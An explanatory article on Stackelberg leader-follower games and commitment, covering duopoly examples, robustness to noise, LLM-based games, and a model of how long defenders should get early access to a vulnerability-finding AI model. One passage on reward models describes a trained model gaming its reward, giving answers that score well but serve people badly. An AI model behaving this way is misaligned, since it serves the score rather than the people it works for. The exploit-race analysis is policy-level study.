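# Leader-Follower and Commitment Models of AI Developers and AI Agents

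## How leader-follower games and commitments work

A leader-follower game is a model from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. One party, the leader, fixes its action or policy first, taking into account how the other party, the follower, will respond. The follower observes the leader's choice and then makes its own. These models are also called Stackelberg games, after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who used them in 1934 to analyse markets with two sellers. Researchers have since applied them to airport patrols, taxes and artificial intelligence. In AI, the leader may be a firm that releases a model other firms build on, a government that sets rules developers must respond to, or an AI agent (a program that acts on somebody's behalf) with a policy that others can study before they deal with it.

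Leader-follower games depend on commitment, which means restricting your own future conduct in a way you can't easily undo. A leader that can quietly change course after the follower has moved has not really moved first. People who use these models therefore have to ask whether the other players would believe a commitment and whether it would be safe to make. Both questions are easier to understand with a numerical example.

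### Two firms in one market

Suppose two firms sell the same product, production costs nothing, and the price is $12 - q_1 - q_2$, where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the amounts the firms sell. Firm 1 earns $q_1(12 - q_1 - q_2)$, which is highest when it sells $(12 - q_2)/2$. This amount is its best response, meaning the choice with the highest payoff given what the other firm does. Firm 2's best response is $(12 - q_1)/2$. Game theorists call a pair of choices that are best responses to each other a Nash equilibrium. If the firms choose at the same time, the only Nash equilibrium is for each to sell 4, so the price is 4 and each firm earns 16.

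Now let firm 1 go first. It knows that firm 2 will answer $q_1$ with $(12 - q_1)/2$, which leaves a price of $(12 - q_1)/2$ and a profit for firm 1 of $q_1(12 - q_1)/2$. That profit peaks at $q_1 = 6$. The leader sells 6 and earns 18, while the follower sells 3 and earns 9. The leader's advantage comes from crowding out: each extra unit it sells makes the follower withhold half a unit, so the price falls only half as fast as it otherwise would. (Buyers gain too, since they get 9 units at a price of 3 where they used to get 8 at a price of 4.)

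When firms choose prices instead of quantities, the follower earns more than the leader. Suppose two firms sell similar but not identical products, and each sells 4 units, minus its own price, plus its rival's price. If they set prices at the same time, both charge 4 and earn 16, as before. If one firm leads, its best price is 6. The follower then charges 5, and the leader earns 18 while the follower earns 25.

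van Damme and Hurkens (2004), in *Endogenous Price Leadership*, give a short argument for why this happens when the firms are identical. The follower could simply match the leader's price, in which case both would earn the same (24 in the example). It undercuts because undercutting pays it more, and the undercutting takes sales away from the leader. The leader still beats the 16 of simultaneous play, because it could always have charged 4. The general pattern is rather stark. von Stengel (2010), in *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games*, showed that in symmetric duopolies, under fairly mild conditions, the follower earns either more than the leader or less than it would have earned in simultaneous play. Nothing in between can occur.

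Von Stackelberg himself saw that both firms often want the same role. Each wants to lead when they compete on quantity and to follow when they compete on price. Van Damme and Hurkens studied price competition in which each firm can either set its price early or wait to see its rival's. Two outcomes are then self-consistent, one with each firm as leader. To choose between them, they used risk dominance, which favours the less risky outcome for players who are unsure what to expect of each other. Under this criterion, the lower-cost firm leads, so the less efficient firm gets the follower role that both prefer.

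### A game with two choices each

A smaller game shows the effect of commitment more clearly. The computer scientists Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm used it in a 2006 paper on computing the best strategy to commit to. The leader chooses U or D, and the follower chooses L or R. In each cell, the leader's payoff comes first.

| | Follower plays L | Follower plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays U** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
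| **Leader plays D** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both players choose at once, the leader plays U, because U gives it a higher payoff than D whichever column the follower chooses. The follower can work this out and plays L. The leader gets 2, and (U, L) is the only Nash equilibrium.

Suppose instead that the leader can commit to D and the follower sees this. The follower now gets 1 from R and 0 from L, so it plays R and the leader gets 3. The leader gains by committing to D, even though D is worse for it in every column.

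The leader can do better still by committing to a lottery. Suppose it commits to playing U with probability $p$ and D otherwise, and the follower knows $p$ but not the outcome of the draw. The follower then averages $p$ from L and $1 - p$ from R. When $p$ is below one half, the follower prefers R and the leader averages $4p + 3(1 - p) = 3 + p$. At an even mixture, that comes to 3.5. When $p$ is above one half, the follower switches to L and the leader's average drops to $1 + p$, which is never more than 2.

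The follower must know the leader's probabilities but not which action the leader has drawn. If the follower saw the result of the coin toss, it would play L after U and R after D, and the leader would average 2.5, less than it gets from committing to D. Conitzer (2016) points out in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* that, in general, randomising over which action to commit to can never beat committing to the best single action. Security planners rely on keeping the draw secret. They can accept attackers knowing how often patrols pass each gate, as long as no outsider knows tonight's route.

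Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, also gets 3.5 from the same payoffs, but wrongly adds that a leader confined to fixed actions captures none of the gain. Committing to D already raises the leader's payoff from 2 to 3. Committing to the even mixture instead gives the leader another half point, but reduces the follower's average payoff from 1, which it earns both in the Nash equilibrium and when the leader commits to D, to 0.5. So a commitment that benefits the leader may or may not benefit anyone else.

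### The definition, and what to do about ties

Write $x$ for the leader's policy, which may be a lottery, and $y$ for the follower's choice. Let $u_L(x, y)$ and $u_F(x, y)$ be their payoffs, and let $BR(x)$ be the set of choices that maximise $u_F(x, y)$, in other words the follower's best responses to $x$. A Stackelberg equilibrium is a policy $x^*$ that solves

$$\max_{x} \; \max_{y \in BR(x)} u_L(x, y),$$

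together with the best response $y^*$ that attains the inner maximum.

The inner maximum matters only when the follower has several equally good replies. It means that the follower chooses whichever of them is best for the leader. Replacing the inner maximum with a minimum gives the unfavourable rule, under which the follower chooses the one that is worst for the leader. Garrido-Merchán calls the first version strong and the second weak. *Stackelberg POMDP* (Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2026) describes the follower's tie-breaking as optimistic or pessimistic.

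In the two-by-two game, the leader's best lottery, $p = 1/2$, leaves the follower indifferent between L and R. The leader gets 3.5 if the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favour by playing R, and 1.5 if the follower plays L. A cautious leader would therefore set $p$ slightly lower, getting 3.49 at $p = 0.49$ or 3.499 at $p = 0.499$. There is then no best policy, since moving $p$ closer to $1/2$ always helps, but the leader can get as close to 3.5 as it likes. This doesn't work in every game. If L and R gave the follower the same payoff whatever the leader did, no change in $p$ would break the tie, and a leader playing U could expect 4 under the favourable tie-breaking rule and 2 under the unfavourable one. Anyone who wants to know how badly a commitment could turn out therefore has good reason to use the unfavourable rule.

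We can find the equilibrium by taking each of the follower's actions in turn, finding the leader's best policy among those that make that action a best response, and comparing the results. To get the follower to play L, the leader needs $p$ of at least one half, and its best choice is $p = 1$, which gives it 2. To get the follower to play R, the leader needs $p$ of at most one half, and the most it can get is 3.5. Conitzer explains that finding the best policy for each action is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly even when the table of payoffs is large.

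Committing to a single action can hurt the leader, as when a player announces "rock" before a game of rock-paper-scissors. If the leader can instead commit to a lottery over actions, the power to commit never hurts it, at least with one leader and one follower who best-responds. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proved that the leader's equilibrium payoffs, taken as a set, are at least as high as its payoffs in the Nash equilibria of the simultaneous game. The idea of the proof is that the leader can always commit to the strategy it would have played in a Nash equilibrium, and the follower's old reply is still a best response to it. In a game of pure conflict, where one side's gain is the other's loss, commitment brings no benefit either, and the best lottery in rock-paper-scissors is still one-third on each action.

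### Why giving up options can help

The leader in the two-by-two game profits from losing the freedom to play U. The American economist Thomas Schelling built an account of bargaining around this oddity. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, put it this way: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". (The idea had come to him in graduate school, as Schelling, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, later recalled, from reading reviews of the founding book of game theory and not the book itself.)

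His main example is the sale of a house. The house is worth 20,000 dollars to the buyer, and a seller who knows this won't believe the buyer's claim that 16,000 is the limit. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit 5,000 for paying more than 16,000 for the house. Any higher price would now cost the buyer more than 21,000 in all, so the buyer's refusal to go higher is credible. The seller can then either accept 16,000 or keep the house.

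The bet is a commitment device, an arrangement that makes a promise binding, and Schelling explained how it can fail. If the seller never learns of the bet, the buyer has given up flexibility and gained nothing. The seller may also offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, and the third party has some reason to accept, because it would collect no forfeit from a sale at 16,000 anyway. Such a contract often just moves the bargaining to someone else. Making the bet with many people at once is harder to undo, since the seller would have to find and pay every one of them.

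### Pledges, commitments, threats and promises

A pledge is a public statement of intended conduct that its maker can withdraw, whereas a commitment is binding. Suppose the leader in the two-by-two game announces D without committing to it. If the follower believed this and played R, the leader could switch to U and get 4 instead of 3. As Conitzer points out, the follower anticipates the switch and plays L, so the announcement achieves nothing. Game theorists use the term "cheap talk" for messages like this, which bind nobody and do not themselves affect payoffs.

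But the line between the two depends on how much the leader would lose by going back on its word. Suppose breaking the pledge would reduce the leader's payoff by 1.5 through lost customers or reputation. Switching to U would then bring $4 - 1.5 = 2.5$, which is less than the 3 it gets by keeping the pledge, so the follower can safely play R. Schelling accepted that a loud declaration could be enough by itself if retreating would cause the speaker an intolerable loss of reputation, a retreat would be discovered, and the other side understood both facts. A pledge or commitment is credible when others have good reason to expect its maker to carry it out, so a pledge can be credible without binding anyone if its maker would want to keep it anyway.

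Threats and promises add a condition. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) describes an ordinary commitment as fixing a course of action and a threat as fixing a course of reaction. The threatener undertakes to do something that it would plainly rather not do when the time comes. (If it would want to do it anyway, Schelling prefers the word "warning".)

For example, suppose firm 2 in the quantity duopoly sells second but publicly commits beforehand to sell 4.5 units if firm 1 sells 3 or fewer, and 12 units, driving the price to zero, if firm 1 sells more. Firm 1 then does best to sell 3 units and earn 13.5, and firm 2 earns 20.25. If firm 1 sold 6 units anyway, firm 2 would have to carry out its threat and earn nothing, although it would prefer to sell 3 units and earn 9. Firm 2 is the leader even though it sells last, because the leader is whoever fixes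 a policy first.

A promise works the same way, but with a reward. In the two-by-two game, the leader could commit to U and promise to pay the follower 1, or slightly more, for playing R. The follower would then have no reason to prefer L, and the leader would keep about 3 of its 4. Once the follower had played R, however, the leader would rather keep the whole 4, so a promise must be binding, just as a threat must. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) studies leaders that can commit to such payments as well as to their own strategies. Threats and promises are both conditional commitments, which AI agents might also make by letting others read their code.

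### What has to be true for the model to apply

A leader-follower model needs four things, and the quantity duopoly shows how much depends on each.

The order of moves has to be fixed. If both firms think they are the leader and each produces 6 units, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything.

The follower has to see the leader's policy. If it cannot see that the leader is selling 6 units and assumes the usual 4, it will sell 4 itself. The price then drops to 2 and the leader earns 12, less than if it had not tried to lead. In practice, a follower often sees the policy imperfectly, and even a little noise can matter a good deal.

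The leader must also be unable to change the policy afterwards. Once the follower has settled on 3 units, the leader would like to cut its own sales from 6 to 4.5, which would raise its profit from 18 to 20.25. A follower that suspects this will not settle on 3, and if the leader can in fact revise its choice, the firms end up back at 4 units each and the leader loses its advantage.

Finally, the leader must be able to predict the follower's response. Against a follower that sells 5 units out of spite or confusion, a leader selling 6 earns just 6. But a follower can be predictable without being rational. Gerstgrasser and colleagues allow followers to respond by any specified procedure, including trial-and-error learning algorithms that may never reach an equilibrium. They prove that solving a suitably constructed single-agent learning problem gives the leader its best commitment against that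 procedure. The guarantee covers only the procedure the leader assumed, so a follower that learns in some other way can still respond unexpectedly.

### Who leads and who follows in AI

Few parties in AI meet all four conditions fully, and most of them lead in one relationship and follow in another.

| Party | How it may lead | How it may follow |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, a firm that trains a general-purpose model | Releases a model, sets its price and terms, or binds itself to a limit | Answers a regulator's rule or a rival's release |
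| Adapter, a firm that fine-tunes or builds on that model | Sets the terms for its own users | Decides what to invest after seeing the developer's model and terms |
| Regulator | Fixes rules, penalties and inspection rates | Writes rules after seeing what developers have released |
| User | Publishes buying standards, if large enough to matter | Changes behaviour in response to a deployed system |
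| Attacker | Binds itself to a threat | Studies a model's defences and picks the weakest point |
| AI agent | Acts on a policy that others can inspect or learn | Observes another party's policy and answers it |

The developer's position as leader has a close counterpart in machine learning. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) surveys cases in which deploying a predictive model changes the behaviour it predicts. For example, a bank trains a model to spot borrowers who will default, and customers then change their payment habits to score well, which undermines the patterns the bank relied on. The bank could keep retraining until its model is the best one for the data that model brings about, which resembles a Nash equilibrium. Or it could anticipate how customers will react and choose the model that does best once they have reacted, which corresponds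 to Stackelberg leadership. This second approach never does worse on the measure the bank is minimising, but it is harder because the bank has to know how people would respond to models it has never deployed. The same framework also covers attackers who craft inputs to fool a model.

The leader-follower framework can also describe how a model is trained. Developers commonly train a language model against a reward model, a second system that imitates how human judges would score its answers. Garrido-Merchán treats the designer who chooses the reward model as the leader and the training process that maximises the score as the follower. In this framing, the reward model is the leader's commitment, and when the trained model gives answers that score well but serve people badly, the follower has made its best response to a badly designed commitment.

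In experiments with a simulated market, Gerstgrasser and colleagues let an online platform lead by committing to a rule for choosing which sellers to display, while the sellers' pricing algorithms adapted to the rule. The rules the platform learned gave consumers an average benefit 8.4% higher than the best fixed price cap did. In another test, two AI agents played a version of the video game *Space Invaders* in which one could sell ammunition to the other. The price and the payoffs moved in favour of whichever agent the researchers made the leader.

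## What happens when a commitment is seen imperfectly or answered unexpectedly

The leader in the two-by-two game raises its payoff from 2 to 3 by committing to D, and to 3.5 by committing to an even lottery between U and D. Both gains depend on the follower seeing the policy exactly and responding exactly as the leader predicts. Real followers often do neither. For example, a rival can only guess at progress that an AI firm keeps secret, and an AI agent may respond differently to the same offer on different days.

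### A move seen through noise

Suppose the leader irrevocably picks U or D, and the follower then gets a signal of the leader's move that is right 99% of the time. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even this small chance of error eliminates the leader's entire advantage.

If the follower is sure the leader has picked D, it plays R whether the signal reads D or U, because it treats a U signal as an error. The leader can then pick U and get 4 instead of 3, so the follower was wrong to be sure of D. The leader therefore doesn't pick D with certainty in any equilibrium.

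If the follower is sure of U instead, it ignores the signal and plays L. The leader then gets 2 from U and 1 from D, so it picks U, as the follower expected. This is the outcome of the game without commitment, and it is the only equilibrium in which neither player randomises. An error rate of one in a million would give the same result. The argument fails only when the signal is perfect, because a follower that sees U then can't attribute this to a signal error.

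van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the argument works only if we ignore equilibria in which players randomise. When the noise is small, Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, give the formula for a game with the same incentives as ours. If the signal errs with probability $\varepsilon$, the leader plays D with probability $1 - \varepsilon$. The follower always plays R after a D signal, and after a U signal it plays R with probability

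$$\frac{1 - 4\varepsilon}{2 - 4\varepsilon}.$$

The leader plays U exactly as often as the signal errs, so a U signal is as likely to be false as true, and the follower is willing to randomise after seeing one. The follower's replies to U signals make the leader indifferent between U and D. The leader averages about 2.99 with 1% noise and 2.88 with 10% noise, close to the 3 it would get if D were perfectly visible.

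This rescue has limits. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computed the equilibria of Bagwell's original example at different noise levels and found that the favourable one disappears when the signal's accuracy drops below 75%. It returns below 25%, because a signal that is usually wrong is also informative. Even at 99% accuracy there are three equilibria: the favourable one, Bagwell's, and a third in which the leader plays D only 1% of the time. Van Damme and Hurkens proposed a theory of equilibrium selection that selects the favourable one, but players who expect Bagwell's equilibrium would have no reason to play differently.

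To test how people play the game, Huck and Müller had 120 economics students at Humboldt University play it for money over five rounds, with a new opponent each time and a signal that was wrong 0%, 1% or 10% of the time. With 1% noise, the number of leaders choosing D rose from 13 to 19 out of 20 between the first round and the last. With 10% noise it rose from 7 to 14, and in a separate ten-round session it rose from 3 to 9 out of 11. With no noise it fell from 15 to 14, apparently because some students got bored.

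The followers' behaviour explains the trend. In the noisy games, they saw a D signal 212 times and answered it with L only 16 times. They took the signal at face value, and the leaders learned to rely on this. Play in the final rounds roughly matched the favourable mixed equilibrium, though there were too few U signals to test the followers' side of it properly. The students' commitments worked because followers didn't reason the way Bagwell's follower does. A more sophisticated follower might be harder to lead.

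Similar trouble arises when the signal is perfect but looking at it lowers the follower's payoff. *The Fragility of Commitment* showed that in many standard games, including the quantity duopoly, even a small reduction of this kind brings equilibrium payoffs down to what they would be if the follower could not look at all. A follower that is sure what it will see has no reason to look, and the leader then has no reason to restrain itself. Mixing helps here too in the two-by-two game. If looking lowers the follower's payoff by 0.01, there is an equilibrium in which the leader plays D 99% of the time and still averages 3, while the follower looks half the time and plays R whenever it doesn't look.

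The guarantee is weaker with more players. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) shows that, except in games with coincidental payoffs, small noise leaves players able to reach approximately at least one of the outcomes that rational players could reach without noise. That outcome may not be the one the leader wanted.

### A lottery known only from its record

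When a leader commits to a lottery, followers usually have to infer its probabilities from past draws. In *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, Muthukumar and Sahai (2019) study a follower that trusts the leader to stick to some lottery, estimates its probabilities from a limited number of draws, and best-responds to the estimate.

If the leader in the two-by-two game uses the even lottery and the follower has seen 101 draws, there is a 50% chance that U has come up more often than D, in which case the follower will play L. Across all samples, this lowers the leader's average payoff from 3.5 to 2.5. More data doesn't help, since U is still in the majority half the time after 100,001 draws. If the leader plays U with probability 0.4 instead, U has a majority in only about 2% of samples of 101, and the leader averages about 3.36.

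Muthukumar and Sahai proved that this fragility is typical of optimal lotteries outside games of pure conflict. They use the same remedy as the one here, which is to move the lottery slightly inside the region where the follower gives the desired response, and to move it less as the follower sees more draws. In games of pure conflict, noise can only help the leader. In one of their examples, a leader can guarantee itself a payoff of 0.5 against a follower who knows its lottery. The same lottery averages 0.75 against a follower who has seen a single draw, because that follower picks the wrong counter half the time.

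### Misjudging the follower

Even a follower that knows the lottery exactly may not respond as the leader planned. At the even mixture the follower is indifferent between L and R, so even a small error about its payoffs can lead the leader to predict the wrong response. Suppose the leader believes the follower gets 1 from the outcome (U, L) when it really gets 1.1. At $p = 1/2$ the follower averages 0.55 from L and 0.5 from R, so it plays L. The leader gets 1.5, less than the 2 it would have had without committing.

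Lowering $p$ slightly, known as shading the mixture, guards against both such mistakes and ties. The last column of this table shows how much the leader can underestimate the follower's payoff from (U, L) before the follower switches to L.

| Probability of U | Leader gets if follower plays R | Leader gets if follower plays L | Follower's expected loss from playing L | Error the leader can afford |
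|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3.50 | 1.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.49 | 3.49 | 1.49 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.45 | 3.45 | 1.45 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 0.40 | 3.40 | 1.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | any |

The leader can be wrong by 22% about the follower's payoff from (U, L) if it gives up 0.05 of its own payoff. Committing to D outright makes the follower's payoff from (U, L) irrelevant, but the leader then gives up 0.5.

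This fragility extends beyond our example. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, call a leader's optimal policy unstable if the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. They proved that if both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the leader has exactly one optimal policy, which is stable if it is a single action and unstable if it is a lottery over actions.

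This is because the leader's payoff changes linearly with its probabilities as long as the follower's response stays the same. The leader therefore gains by continuing in one direction until it either always plays a single action or reaches a point where the follower is about to switch. At a switching point, the leader would be indifferent between the follower's two responses only by coincidence. In our game, they are worth 3.5 and 1.5 to the leader. Bulinski and colleagues also show that a very small gap between the two values is unlikely when the leader's payoffs are drawn from a wide range.

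A leader can still usually get as close as it likes to its optimal payoff by shading its commitment, but pursuing the last fraction of that payoff leaves it almost no room for error.

### Robust versions of the equilibrium

One way to decide how far the leader should shade is to model the follower's mistakes. Under quantal response, a common model of imperfect choice, the follower picks each action with a probability that rises with its payoff. Suppose the follower plays R with probability $1/(1 + e^{-10(1 - 2p)})$. At $p = 1/2$, it is equally likely to play either action, and the leader averages 2.5. The leader's best choice is about $p = 0.32$, which yields about 3.27. This result is reliable only to the extent that the assumed formula describes the follower accurately.

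Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, ask for less information. They assume only that the follower picks some response that costs it less than $\delta$ compared with its best one, and that it picks whichever of these is worst for the leader. If $BR_\delta(x)$ is the set of such responses to a policy $x$, the leader solves

$$\max_{x} \; \min_{y \in BR_\delta(x)} u_L(x, y).$$

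The cause of the follower's mistake doesn't matter. The leader may have misjudged the follower's payoffs, or the follower may have misread the policy or be bad at optimising. In the two-by-two game, the leader needs the follower to lose at least $\delta$ by playing L, so it sets $p = (1 - \delta)/2$ and gets $3.5 - \delta/2$. With $\delta = 0.1$, the leader gets the 3.45 shown in the table.

Gan and colleagues also give a general bound on how much payoff the leader loses by adding this protection. Let $\Delta$ be the largest margin such that, for each of the follower's actions, the leader has a policy that makes that action better for the follower than every other action by at least $\Delta$. If the payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and $\delta$ is smaller than $\Delta$, the leader loses at most $\delta/\Delta$. The proof blends the ordinary optimal policy with one that strongly favours the desired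 response, as shading towards D does.

The protection can fail abruptly once the follower's possible mistakes exceed $\Delta$, which is 1 in our game. At $\delta = 1$ the leader can still guarantee itself 3 by committing to D. If $\delta$ is any higher, the follower might play L whatever the leader does, and the leader can guarantee itself only 2, by playing U. Robust policies are also harder to find. Gan and colleagues proved that even approximating them closely is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for large games, though the problem is manageable when the follower has only a few actions.

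A worst-case assumption makes particular sense when there are several followers. A lone follower loses nothing by breaking a tie in the leader's favour, but several followers may have several equilibria among themselves and strongly prefer some to others. Suppose a developer pays 1 to open a platform and earns 4 if two adapters both build on it, and each adapter wants to build only if the other does. The developer gains 3 if both build and loses 1 if neither does, and both outcomes are equilibria for the adapters. Li, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader*, warn that a leader can do disastrously if it counts on its favourite equilibrium, and they analyse a leader that plans for the worst one. They also allow for followers that are only close to equilibrium, because a tiny change in the leader's policy can completely change the set of exact equilibria.

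A leader can do worse against a follower that only wants an acceptable payoff than against one that maximises its payoff. Researchers had conjectured that this could not happen, but Bulinski and colleagues found counterexamples. In these, the leader could steer a maximising follower with a lottery because that follower wanted more than the minimum acceptable payoff. The conjecture does hold whenever the leader's optimal policy against a maximising follower is a single action.

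### When the follower is a language model

A language model's response depends on its instructions, the rest of its context and partly on chance. The leader may see none of these, so it can't work out the follower's best response from a table of payoffs alone. *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (Zhu, 2025) adapts the leader-follower framework to this situation. The leader chooses a prompt, from which its language model generates a message. The follower reads the message and chooses its own prompt, from which its model produces a probability distribution over responses. The players thus choose how their models will reason, and the models' actions follow from that reasoning.

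If the leader knew the follower's model and information, it could choose the prompt that does best against the follower's actual responses, much as in an ordinary Stackelberg game. Since it usually doesn't, Zhu has it form a conjecture, which is a guess, drawn from some family of possible models, at how the follower responds to each message. Write $x$ for the leader's prompt, $m$ for the message, $y$ for the follower's response, $\mu_\xi$ for the conjecture with parameters $\xi$, and $\sigma$ for the follower's actual behaviour. A conjectural reasoning equilibrium is a pair $(x^*, \xi^*)$ that satisfies two conditions:

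$$x^* \in \arg\max_{x} \; \mathbb{E}_{m \sim x} \, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu_{\xi^*}(m)} \left[ u_L(m, y) \right],$$

$$\xi^* \in \arg\min_{\xi} \; \mathbb{E}_{m \sim x^*} \left[ \mathrm{KL}\big(\mu_\xi(m) \,\|\, \sigma(m)\big) \right].$$

The first means that the leader's prompt is the best one if its conjecture is right. The second means that the conjecture is the closest in its family to the follower's actual behaviour, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

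The second condition requires the conjecture to be correct only for messages the leader actually sends, so the leader can be wrong indefinitely about the rest. Suppose the leader's message announces a lottery in the two-by-two game, and the leader believes the follower will switch to L once the probability of U exceeds 0.3. It commits to 0.3, sees R every time and earns 3.3. Its conjecture fits the evidence, so it never discovers that the true switching point is 0.5. A leader that believed the switching point was 0.6 would soon discover its mistake, because the follower would answer its lottery with L and leave it with a lower payoff. Excessive caution can therefore last longer than excessive optimism, which tends to get corrected.

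Zhu also claims that all of the follower's optimal prompts lead to the same behaviour. This can't be right in general, because a follower that is indifferent between L and R could use a prompt that always produces L or one that always produces R. The problem of ties therefore also arises with language models. Zhu's security example uses assumed probabilities, so it does not show how predictable real models are. A leader would have to measure predictability for the model it faces, and again whenever the model or its instructions changed.

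## A developer choosing when and to whom to release a model

An AI model that finds security flaws in software helps both people who want to fix the flaws and people who want to exploit them. A developer that releases such a model is therefore a leader with two opposing followers. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) modelled this situation to find out how long defenders should have a new model before attackers can use it.

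Landolt and colleagues start from responsible disclosure, the custom of telling a software maker about a flaw privately and publishing the details later, usually after 90 days. The delay gives the maker time to write a fix, but it protects nobody if attackers can cheaply find the same flaw with AI. They therefore apply the delay to the release of the AI model instead of the publication of the flaw.

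### The race between patching and exploiting

The developer has three options. It can release the model publicly, so that both sides get it at once. It can give defenders early access and release the model to everyone else after $W$ rounds, each representing a week. Or it can embargo the model, withholding it from both sides for all 48 rounds of the game. Anyone without the new model uses the previous one.

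The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users then install the patch on another 11% of machines each week. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build a working exploit, and can then attack every week. It can also wait for the patch and use it to find the flaw. Each side attempts one step a week, and its AI model determines the chance of success. An attack does 1 unit of damage if no machine has the patch, and proportionally less as the patch spreads.

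A step that succeeds with probability $\kappa$ takes $1/\kappa$ weeks on average. The success rates that Landolt and colleagues use give the following averages for a single flaw, if both sides have the same model and work straight through their steps. The first two models are from OpenAI, and the other three are versions of Anthropic's Claude.

| Model both sides use | Weeks until the defender ships a patch | Weeks until the attacker has an exploit |
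|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.7 | 39.3 |
| o4-mini | 21.0 | 22.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.0 | 14.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.2 | 11.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 10.2 | 7.1 |

In Landolt and colleagues' figures, the attacker finishes before the defender only with the three newest models. They attribute the attacker's lead to its having fewer steps, but the attacker overtakes the defender because the estimated success rate for writing exploits rises more than sixfold between GPT-4o and Mythos Preview, while the rate for writing patches rises less than fourfold.

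Giving the defender early access reverses which side finishes first. A defender with Mythos Preview ships its patch after 10.2 weeks on average, while an attacker still using Opus 4.6 needs 11.7 weeks to build an exploit.

### Solving the game from the last round

Landolt and colleagues solve the contest by backward induction, working out the last round first and then moving back one round at a time. Suppose one round remains, the attacker has a working exploit and no patch is out. The attack does 1 unit of damage, so the situation is worth −1 to the defender. Now suppose two rounds remain and the defender has a tested patch. If the defender ships it now, this round's attack still does 1 unit of damage but the next round's does only 0.89, for a value of −1.89. If the defender never ships it, the value is −2.

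In general, both sides choose their actions at the same time, so each may want to randomise. Write $\theta$ for the current situation, meaning the round and how far each side has got with each flaw. $M(\theta)$ is a table with a row for each of the defender's actions and a column for each of the attacker's. Each entry adds the defender's loss this round to the expected value of the situation that follows. If $x$ and $y$ are the two sides' lotteries over actions, the value to the defender is

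$$V(\theta) = \max_{x} \min_{y} \; x^{\top} M(\theta)\, y.$$

Working back to the first round gives the damage the defender should expect under a given release policy. Subtracting a small cost for each action the defender takes gives its welfare, $u_D(W)$. The developer's payoff is

$$U(W) = u_D(W) - c\,\ell(W),$$

where $\ell(W)$ is the number of rounds for which it keeps the model from attackers and $c$ is the cost of each round of delay. There are only 50 possible policies, so the researchers solve the contest for each one and pick the policy with the highest payoff.

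### How long the head start should last

When the attacker and the defender get each new model at the same time, moving from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises attack frequency by about a quarter, from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender's welfare barely changes, from −13.79 to −13.22. Better models speed up patch development, but they also let attacks start sooner, and users install patches no faster than before.

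If the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker has only Opus 4.6, welfare rises by 3.75 to −9.47. The best policy in this case is 24 weeks of early access, which achieves 3.48 of that gain and cuts attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27. With $c$ set at 0.05, the delay reduces the developer's payoff by 1.2, leaving it 2.28 higher than with a public release. Another 24 weeks would subtract a further 1.2 and add at most about 0.27 to welfare. An embargo subtracts 2.4 and gives the defender no head start.

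These figures are for two flaws. With one flaw, the best window is 12 weeks. Landolt and colleagues don't solve the game for more than three, because the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of flaws, so their model is of little use for choosing a window for software with thousands of flaws.

The case for some head start is more robust. The researchers re-solved the one-flaw game 150 times for each of the four steps from one model to the next, varying the success rates each time. Early access was the best policy in 80% of those runs for the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 and in 95% for the step to Mythos Preview. The other two steps fell in between.

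These percentages depend on success rates estimated by OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Landolt and colleagues had the model play five experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer, and estimate the rates from published test results. The simulated draws vary the rates only as much as these personas disagreed. Since one model played all five, their estimates probably share many of its errors, and the true uncertainty is likely larger.

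The cost of delay is even less certain because there are no public data on it. The researchers chose 0.05 a week from the range in which the best window is neither zero nor the maximum. At a cost above 0.145 a week, a 24-week window would be worse than releasing at once, though a shorter one might still be better. The formula also assumes the developer cares about harm to defenders as much as about its own losses. If the developer gave that harm a third as much weight, the 24-week window would bring it a benefit of 1.16 at a cost of 1.2. Landolt and colleagues accept that a developer may choose a shorter window than is best for society.

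The defender in their model can also see the attacker's exact progress, which no real defender can. They argue that this overstates the defender's strength without changing which policy is best. That may be right, but they did not solve a version in which the attacker's progress is hidden.

### What happened with Project Glasswing

Anthropic had already begun a programme of this kind. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how, on 7 April 2026, the company gave Mythos Preview to a group of partners that included Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Landolt and colleagues wrote their paper afterwards and used Mythos Preview as their main case, so any match between their paper and Anthropic's programme is not a successful forecast.

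Anthropic set no date for ending the head start. It said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available and would need better safeguards before releasing models of that class widely. This was only a pledge, but the lack of a binding date matters less here than in the two-by-two game, because defenders have good reason to patch quickly whatever the developer announces.

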